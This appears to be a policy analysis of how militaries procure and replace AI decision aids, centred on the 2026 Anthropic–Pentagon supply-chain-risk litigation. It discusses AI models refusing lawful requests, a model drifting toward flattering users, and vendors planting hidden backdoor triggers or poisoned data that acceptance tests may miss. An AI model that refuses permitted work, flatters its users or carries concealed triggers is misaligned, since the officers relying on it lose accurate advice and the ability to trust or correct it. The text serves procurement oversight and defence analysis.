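A command could avoid most of this work by freezing a version for as long as the vendor allows, or indefinitely if the model's weights are open. But the frozen model would keep every known flaw. An adversary who discovered a text that hijacks the model could keep using it for as long as the model stayed in service, whereas an update might happen to remove the vulnerability. The model's general knowledge would also become outdated, although document retrieval can supply recent facts.

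It would also fall behind other models, which was Michael's objection to depending on a single one. This is a good argument for being able to change models quickly, but a weaker one for changing them often, because a model that leads on general benchmarks may do no better at a command's own tasks, and each change takes staff time and creates new errors.

Customers who accept every upgrade can also fall behind. In May 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, as the Azure Government replacement for a version of GPT-4o due to retire that October. Customers who followed the schedule would have moved to a model almost 18 months old. The newest model on the list was GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

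The most sensible policy is for the command to review new base models on a fixed schedule, perhaps twice a year, and adopt one only if it does better on the command's own cases. Security flaws need a faster response. The integrator can often reduce the danger at once by tightening a runtime filter or removing one of the aid's permissions, then run the shorter test set the same day, because a hurried fix can also block lawful requests.

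### What a new version does to officers' trust

Officers who use an aid for months learn where it goes wrong and check those places. This knowledge applies to only one version of the model, so an unannounced update makes it out of date.

Suppose the planning aid makes an error in 100 of every 1,000 drafts, and 80 of those errors concern which ships are available. The officers know this, so they catch 90% of the errors about ships but only 10% of the rest, and 26 errors get through. A new version makes only 80 errors per 1,000 drafts, but 20 concern ships and 60 concern something else. If the officers keep checking the same way, 56 errors get through, so the plans are worse even though the model makes fewer errors.

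A regression test can expose this problem if it lists the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Officers could study examples of these new errors before the change, and the staff could repeat the exercise with planted errors to see whether the officers catch them. The interface should show the version and the date of the last change, so that officers know when they can no longer rely on their experience with the earlier version.

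Stated confidence can mislead in the same way. When Mistral's service changed, its average stated confidence in its judgements of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Yet its answers became more consistent between runs and, on average, 40% closer to those of the other chatbots. Vasilyev had no correct answers to compare them with, so they may not have been more accurate. But an officer who had learned to disregard anything below a 4 would have started disregarding most of the advice, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

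Users' approval is a poor test of a new version. Maven's users may prefer the newer ChatGPT because it helps them plan better or because it flatters them, since people who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it too. The staff can measure the effect on planning more directly by comparing the final plans officers make with the old and new versions, without telling the scorers which version was used for each plan.

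## Whether a vendor can alter a delivered model: the Anthropic dispute

A delivered model should be safer from unannounced updates than a hosted one, because the vendor cannot enter the environment where it runs. In 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless argued in two federal courts that Anthropic's delivered models endangered military operations. The courts reached opposite results, and the cases produced unusually detailed public evidence about what a vendor can do to a delivered model.

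### From a contract clause to a designation

Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon accepted these limits for two years and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

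Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should determine how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. If so, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company's answer.

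On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable", but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on March 3. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

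In procurement law, a supply-chain risk is the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a product the government relies on. Hegseth invoked two laws that define this risk differently. Section 3252 of the US military code covers an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function. Anthropic challenged the use of Section 3252 in California. Congress reserved cases under the 2018 act for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there.

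### The Pentagon's memorandum and the evidence

The government's technical case came from a four-page memorandum Michael wrote on March 2, after Hegseth had announced his decision. The table compares the memorandum's claims with the evidence the California court reviewed.

| Claim in the memorandum | Evidence in the California case | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | It cannot access or shut down a deployed model | Hidden behaviour already in the weights could make the model fail |
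| Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour during an operation | It would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would have to approve and install | The same, or a change by whoever runs the servers |
| Claude could "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduces new data | A deployed model is static and does not change by itself | The model's knowledge becomes outdated |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it | Tests can miss a trigger |

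Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, but the government's conduct in the case makes it more credible. The Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were well placed to show that the company had access. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

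This is good evidence that Anthropic could not change Claude while the Pentagon was using it. The evidence covers only models delivered in this way, and only changes made by the vendor. A cloud provider or contractor still runs the servers, and could change the standing instructions, filters or serving software without altering the weights. If the planning aid's advice changes from one week to the next, the officer cannot rule out such a change just because the vendor has no access to the delivered model.

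A command that buys an aid can check the vendor's declaration itself. It can compare the hash of the installed weights with the one it recorded at the acceptance test, list everyone who can replace the file, and run the aid for a week with all outside connections cut. It can also move the system clock forward to see whether a licence expires. If the aid keeps working, the command has its own evidence that the aid won't stop during an operation because of a routine dependence on the vendor.

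### What a static model can still do

If a vendor trains a hidden trigger into a model, the model can later start to behave differently without any change to its weights or further access by the vendor. The government's lawyers argued similarly that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

This is technically possible. The California court replied that the Pentagon tests each model with the kinds of prompts it intends to use, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. That was a fair conclusion from the evidence submitted, but it should not reassure a buyer much, because even a large acceptance test will probably miss a rare trigger. Published research would have supported the government on this point, although it would have applied equally to every other vendor.

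The government had no evidence that Anthropic had planted anything or intended to. It audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

Restrictions that a vendor openly trains into a model are a more ordinary problem. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic has disabled Claude's ability to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow broad principles. The limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance existed only in the contract. But a model trained on broad principles might still refuse to carry out part of an autonomous strike, even if nobody had trained it on that specific case.

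Testers can find refusals of this kind much more easily than hidden triggers, because they only have to make the request. The Pentagon could have given Claude Gov a few hundred lawful requests close to the two limits and counted how many it refused. That would have shown how far Anthropic's objections had affected the model itself. The California court found that the government's record did not discuss its ability to test the models, or why testing would not reveal drift or hidden biases.

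A new version of Claude is harder to deal with than a delivered one because Anthropic decides how to train it, even though the Pentagon decides when to install it. Keeping the old version indefinitely has the drawbacks described earlier. When Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges' explanation that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

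### The two rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not at a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its notices to Congress did not discuss less drastic measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

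Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She thought officials had not behaved as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a risk. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

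On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk under the 2018 act. The majority gave three reasons:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform.
- These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
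- A dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

The restrictions and refusals are real, but they are weak evidence about the model the armed forces were using. The best-documented refusals are those encountered by the CDC, which was using the commercial version of Claude.

Accounts of the overseas operation differ. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it. Bot Mutiny cites news reports in the case file that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It adds that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The California court noted that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use. It was undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that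 Anthropic did not object. The episode therefore shows that the Pentagon had doubts, but not that Claude had failed. Such doubts can still matter, because a commander has to decide before an operation whether to depend on a tool.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Conduct the law covers | Covert, hostile acts by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
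| Anthropic's lack of access to running models | Showed that the main fear was unfounded | Did not settle the matter, because the company trains each new version |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two rulings conflict less on the law than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. The clearest conflict is over the Pentagon's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and acted only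 when the contract talks broke down.

Lin had pointed out a problem with this explanation. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, signing the "any lawful use" clause would not have removed that risk. The Pentagon may have been concerned about both permission and secret alteration, but the clause could only have resolved the concern about permission.

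The courts reviewed whether the government had acted lawfully and had adequate reasons, and neither tested Claude. The D.C. Circuit's majority also thought that national security decisions deserved particular deference. Its ruling is therefore not a finding that Claude would fail in an operation, or that Anthropic could alter a model already in use. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work.

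### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act. CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, gives a detailed account in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

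Henderson thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under the majority's definition, she wrote, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a manipulator. She concluded that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Because this decided the case for her, she did not consider whether the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment.

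The wording of the law gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts and wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary". Both choices favour the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, so it is natural to read it as another hostile act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a different purpose.

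On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

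The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Buyers and contractors should treat the exclusion as in force but not as settled law.

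### The running model, the next model and the supplier

The litigation combined three separate concerns: that a vendor could change a model already in use, that it could shape its next model, and that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

How much control a vendor has over a model in use depends on how the buyer runs it. Anthropic had no control over its models once it had delivered them to the Pentagon, whereas OpenAI can update the filters on its models for classified networks. Michael's fear that a model might change during an operation therefore applies more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's, even though OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause.

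Any vendor could add a restriction, remove one or plant a trigger in its next model before delivering it. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. At the hearing in May, the D.C. Circuit's judges raised concerns that would apply equally to ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

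All the major vendors also build restrictions into their models, and Anthropic's are not the strictest. In the veterans' test, the public version of GPT-5.2 refused far more often than the public version of Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If a product is a risk because its restrictions stop government users from completing tasks, the Pentagon would have to examine every vendor's models for such restrictions, including models from vendors that have accepted its terms.

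Of the three concerns, only trust in the supplier was specific to Anthropic. The Pentagon's best argument is that a power all vendors have is more worrying in a company that objects to some military uses. Anthropic believes that Claude is not ready for lethal autonomous warfare, so it might train a later version to avoid that work. Even if it did so openly and for good reasons, a commander could be left with a tool that refuses a lawful order. The Pentagon can reasonably prefer a supplier without such objections, and nobody in the litigation disputed its right to choose one.

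The argument is much weaker as grounds for suspecting sabotage. A company that planned to corrupt its models secretly would have had good reason to sign the clause and keep its contract. Nor can the Pentagon tell from a signature what is in the weights. If it penalises vendors that state their objections, others may keep theirs private, and the Pentagon would then know less about the models it buys. Henderson raised a related concern that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

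The scope of the California designation also fits a concern about the supplier better than one about the software. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the court the designation under Section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid this by other means. But if it had feared a poisoned model, it would have excluded generated code among the first things, because a flaw in the code would remain after Claude was removed.

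## Contract terms, incident reports and replacing a vendor

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a contract term on permitted uses, which cannot change a model's weights. Other terms can reduce some of the risks a buyer inherits, mainly those that the vendor knows about and controls. For example, a vendor can promise a year's warning before it withdraws a model, because it decides when to do so. A promise that the model has no hidden trigger would not be useful, because the vendor may have trained the model on a poisoned web page without noticing. Adding a penalty clause would not help much, since compensation does not undo a failed operation.

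| Inherited risk | What a contract can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | Limit who can touch the data and weights, and require prompt reports | A trigger that neither side knows about |
| Unplanned tendency, such as a lean towards force | Secure the vendor's test results and the right to test | The tendency, until somebody retrains the model |
| Civilian refusals | Set a maximum refusal rate for an agreed set of lawful requests | Refusals of requests outside that set |
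| Foreign origin | Make the vendor name every parent model | Whatever the model learned from those parents |
| Change of version | Fix the notice, the lifetime and the overlap | Sudden withdrawal after a security flaw, a bankruptcy or a government ban |

### Terms worth negotiating

1. Notice of changes. The clause should define a change to include hidden instructions, runtime filters, routing and numerical precision as well as weights. The vendor can make an urgent security fix first, provided it tells the customer the same day.
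2. A guaranteed life for each pinned version. The 60 days' notice in vendors' public terms is too short for many military systems. The buyer should estimate how long it needs to adapt, test and field a replacement, and ask for at least that much notice.
3. Rights to test and to share the results inside government. Testing should include simulated attacks and, for a delivered model, scanning the weights. Without the right to share, two commands could each pay to discover the same fault.
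4. Disclosure of training sources and known faults. A vendor that won't reveal its dataset can still describe the kinds of sources it used, name the models that helped make the data, and list the faults its own tests found.
5. Access controls on the weights. The vendor should limit who can read or replace the file, require two people to approve each change, and keep a log. This makes theft and sabotage by an employee harder, but does nothing about poisoned web pages.
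6. Weights in escrow. A neutral third party holds a copy and releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or withdraws the model. The customer also needs a licence, the serving software and suitable chips, so it should rehearse starting the model from the stored copy. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target.
7. Help with leaving. The vendor should keep the old service running during the change and hand over the customer's training records, instructions and logs in a usable format.

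The contract should also settle who owns the fine-tuned weights. The National Law Review lists this among the open questions in Pentagon contracts, because the standard data rights clauses were not designed for AI. If a command can secure either the fine-tuned weights or the training records, but not both, it should choose the records, because the weights don't transfer to a new base model.

Vendors will resist some of these terms, especially escrow, and a single headquarters has little power to insist on them. The Pentagon as a whole has more, and it persuaded Google to adjust filters at the government's request, though OpenAI kept full discretion over its own filters. Escrow would not have solved the problem with Claude, because the Pentagon itself had excluded the vendor.

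### What the law already requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains several provisions on AI security. Most of them bind the Pentagon rather than its vendors.

The clearest prohibition is based on where an AI system comes from. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the ban on DeepSeek and High-Flyer described earlier also covers AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which supports Booz Allen's broader reading of it. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case, for research and evaluation or for work such as counterintelligence, so analysts could still study a Chinese model.

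*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, hostile instructions hidden in prompts, and supply-chain attacks. Congress also asked for a report by August 31, 2026, on gaps in the department's defences.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) comes closest to the contract terms above. In it, the U.S. Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework covering data poisoning, tampering, theft, insider threats and incident reporting, and then to amend its procurement rules so that contractors must follow the framework. The section covers model weights, training data and evaluation software, and applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department, whatever the size of its contract.

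However, Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contractor rules, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out. Congress also told the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, including the one that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. That scheme began with the act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to complete. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to start in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Until the new procurement rules exist, a command that wants these protections has to write them into its own contracts.

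The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) sets firmer dates for testing. A Pentagon team must complete a standard method for assessing AI models by June 1, 2027, including testing procedures and requirements to document how developers built the models. The Pentagon must then assess every major AI system by January 1, 2028. Under Microsoft's 18-month rule, any model launched before July 2026 will no longer be available on Azure Government by then.

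To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. Maven easily passes that threshold, but the planning aid in the earlier example might not if only one headquarters used it. A small aid that helps choose between military options could therefore be exempt from an assessment required for a widely used office tool.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent, the bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.

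| What the company would have to do | When |
|---|---|
| Disclose its security practices, who has access to the weights and training, and past incidents | As the new rules specify |
| Certify that this information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report national security incidents, such as theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Report material vulnerabilities or worrying model conduct | Within seven days of finding that the problem is material |

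The disclosures would include past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. Buyers can rarely get this information any other way, because vendors often observe such behaviour in private tests.

The seven-day limit starts only when the company decides that a problem is material, so a company that took a month to decide could report the problem 37 days after first seeing it. Even with a delay of only seven days, a headquarters that sends its aid 1,000 requests a day would send 7,000 before the report was made. The reports would also go to the Pentagon's leadership and reach a command only if the leadership passed them on, so a command still needs its own right to be notified directly.

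The threshold would leave out many suppliers. Even the four developers with $200 million contracts might fall below it if the rules count the amount spent rather than the contract ceiling. Small firms that build military models would probably fall below it too. If an integrator downloaded an open-weight model, the model's developer would have no contract to count.

There is no public sign that the Senate has voted on the bill, so it has no legal force. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

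The House has considered related measures for the fiscal year 2027 defence authorisation act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats. A subcommittee draft from May went further, proposing a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026) reports that no federal programme of this kind existed.

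The subcommittee's proposal would complement the Senate bill by letting service members, civilian staff and subcontractors report problems too. The proposal counts a material decline in performance as an incident, so an officer could report that an aid had begun to flatter its users. The Senate bill's category of worrying conduct might not cover this.

The protection for people who report is weaker. A contractor who reported in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so an agency could still act by citing another reason. Brown and colleagues, lawyers who advise such companies, also expect some contractors to hesitate to show the government unfinished models. This concern is reasonable, but it applies less to models already in service.

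The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On November 2, industry groups were still lobbying to add provisions, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

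### The move off Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public example of replacing a base model already in use. A March 2026 order gave offices 180 days to remove it. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites a Reuters report from that month in which military users said dropping Claude was "not so easy".

On September 10, Emil Michael estimated that the migration of classified work was about 90% complete and expected the rest to be finished by the end of the month. If the 180 days began in the first week of March, they had just run out, so the remaining work was late. Vincent does not explain what the 90% measures. If it counts systems, the remaining ones could include the hardest to change.

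Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cite reports of difficulty that date from March, which are weak evidence about the autumn. Michael's main evidence of success is that Maven's users preferred the new models, and he was defending a decision he had helped to make. Neither account includes a test of whether officers plan better or worse than before.

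The change also affected companies that supply the Pentagon. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and contractors unsure whether they had to re-engineer their products. The trade associations supported Anthropic in court, so they had reason to emphasise the harm. But their example of contractors trying to work out their duties from officials' social media posts shows why an order to remove a model should state which uses it covers.

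The scope of these restrictions matters most for coding assistants. The Justice Department said contractors could still write software with Claude, but that assurance concerned only the designation under Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit later upheld an exclusion under a different law, whose regulations, according to TechNet, cover anything a contractor uses in performing the affected contract. A contractor should therefore ask for written instructions before relying on the earlier assurance.

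Changing the base model means redoing much of the work on a decision aid.

| Part of the aid | What the command can reuse | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training records | Train the new model and check what the training changed |
| Standing instructions | The rules they express | Reword them for the new model and test the wording |
| Documents and tools | Files and calculating programs | Confirm that the new model uses them correctly |
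| Filters and permissions | The list of permitted actions | Check for blocked answers and new ways round the limits |
| Tests | Cases and pass marks | Run the acceptance test, including crisis advice and refusals |
| Security approval | Evidence about unchanged parts | Obtain approval for the new model and wherever it runs |
| User training | Exercises with planted errors | Teach officers the new model's typical mistakes |

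The regression test described earlier shows which abilities the aid has lost. The command also needs a list of every product that depends on the old model, including contractors' tools. It should compile this list when it buys the aid, because contractors may find the list much harder to reconstruct after an urgent order to leave the vendor.

A vendor can also end the relationship. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The vendor's duty to help the military move to a replacement should therefore apply whichever side ends the contract.

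### Whether several vendors are safer

Michael's view that relying on a single model was a mistake also supports using several vendors. With several, the department has more bargaining power over contract terms and can leave one vendor without stopping work, but only if another model is ready. The May agreements with eight companies gave the Pentagon more potential suppliers, but a command still has to adapt and test a second model before relying on it.

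Using several vendors offers less protection against faults that their models share because of similar training data. Four model families leaned the same way in the tests based on UN Security Council records, which may be an example of such a fault.

Faults with a shared cause limit the protection gained by adding vendors. Suppose, using invented figures, that each model has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, and that 0.5 percentage points of that comes from a cause that affects all models at once, such as widely copied poisoned pages. Using four vendors instead of one lowers the chance that every model is faulty from 2% to about 0.5%, and a fifth vendor would barely reduce it. The chance that at least one model is faulty rises from 2% to about 6%.

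A command can measure part of this overlap by running the same cases on two models. If each model gets 68 of 680 cases wrong and their errors are independent, both should get about 7 of the same cases wrong. If both get 40 of the same cases wrong, the second model is a poor check on the first, although it may still be a useful replacement if the vendor leaves. This comparison cannot reveal shared triggers that are absent from the test cases.

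Each additional vendor also means more people with access to weights, more servers to inspect and more versions to test. Three vendors that each release two versions a year would require six acceptance tests instead of two. For most commands, one main model and one tested standby built on a different foundation model would be easier to manage. Sending the standby a small share of real requests would keep officers familiar with its mistakes.

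The staff should also practise planning without any model, in case a fault affects both models. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. This rule may teach people to use the tools, but if a command applied it to all its planning, a shared fault could affect all of that work.

### The wider dependence on technology companies

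Toh and Mullins argue that changing AI vendors does not fix a deeper problem. They say the US government has outsourced military technology since the late 1970s and lost much of its own ability to build, maintain and buy it. Competition was supposed to lower costs, but the industry consolidated and the savings mostly did not appear. The military mostly rents access to AI, which limits its control over the models and data that guide its decisions.

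Maven illustrates their argument, because the Pentagon replaced the language model but kept Palantir's platform. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. The Marine Corps message quoted earlier calls the platform government-owned. Both descriptions could be partly right if the government owns its data and its own installation while Palantir owns the software. The contract would have to specify which parts the Pentagon could keep if it left Palantir.

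Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* makes a related criticism of the 2026 defence act. Congress seems to have rejected subscriptions for missile defence, under which companies would own the system and license it to the Pentagon, but did not address similar arrangements for surveillance and targeting. Critics fear that contractors could restrict or shut off a system they own. Terms on access and exit are therefore at least as important in Maven's platform contract as in the contract for the model.

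Toh and Mullins would let the Pentagon keep buying commercial technology. They also want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems, and to accept the initial cost and inefficiency. Rebuilding this ability is more feasible than pretraining a national model that keeps up with those of the leading companies. It would also make vendors easier to replace, because the command would control the training records, test cases and document collections it needs to adapt and test the next model.
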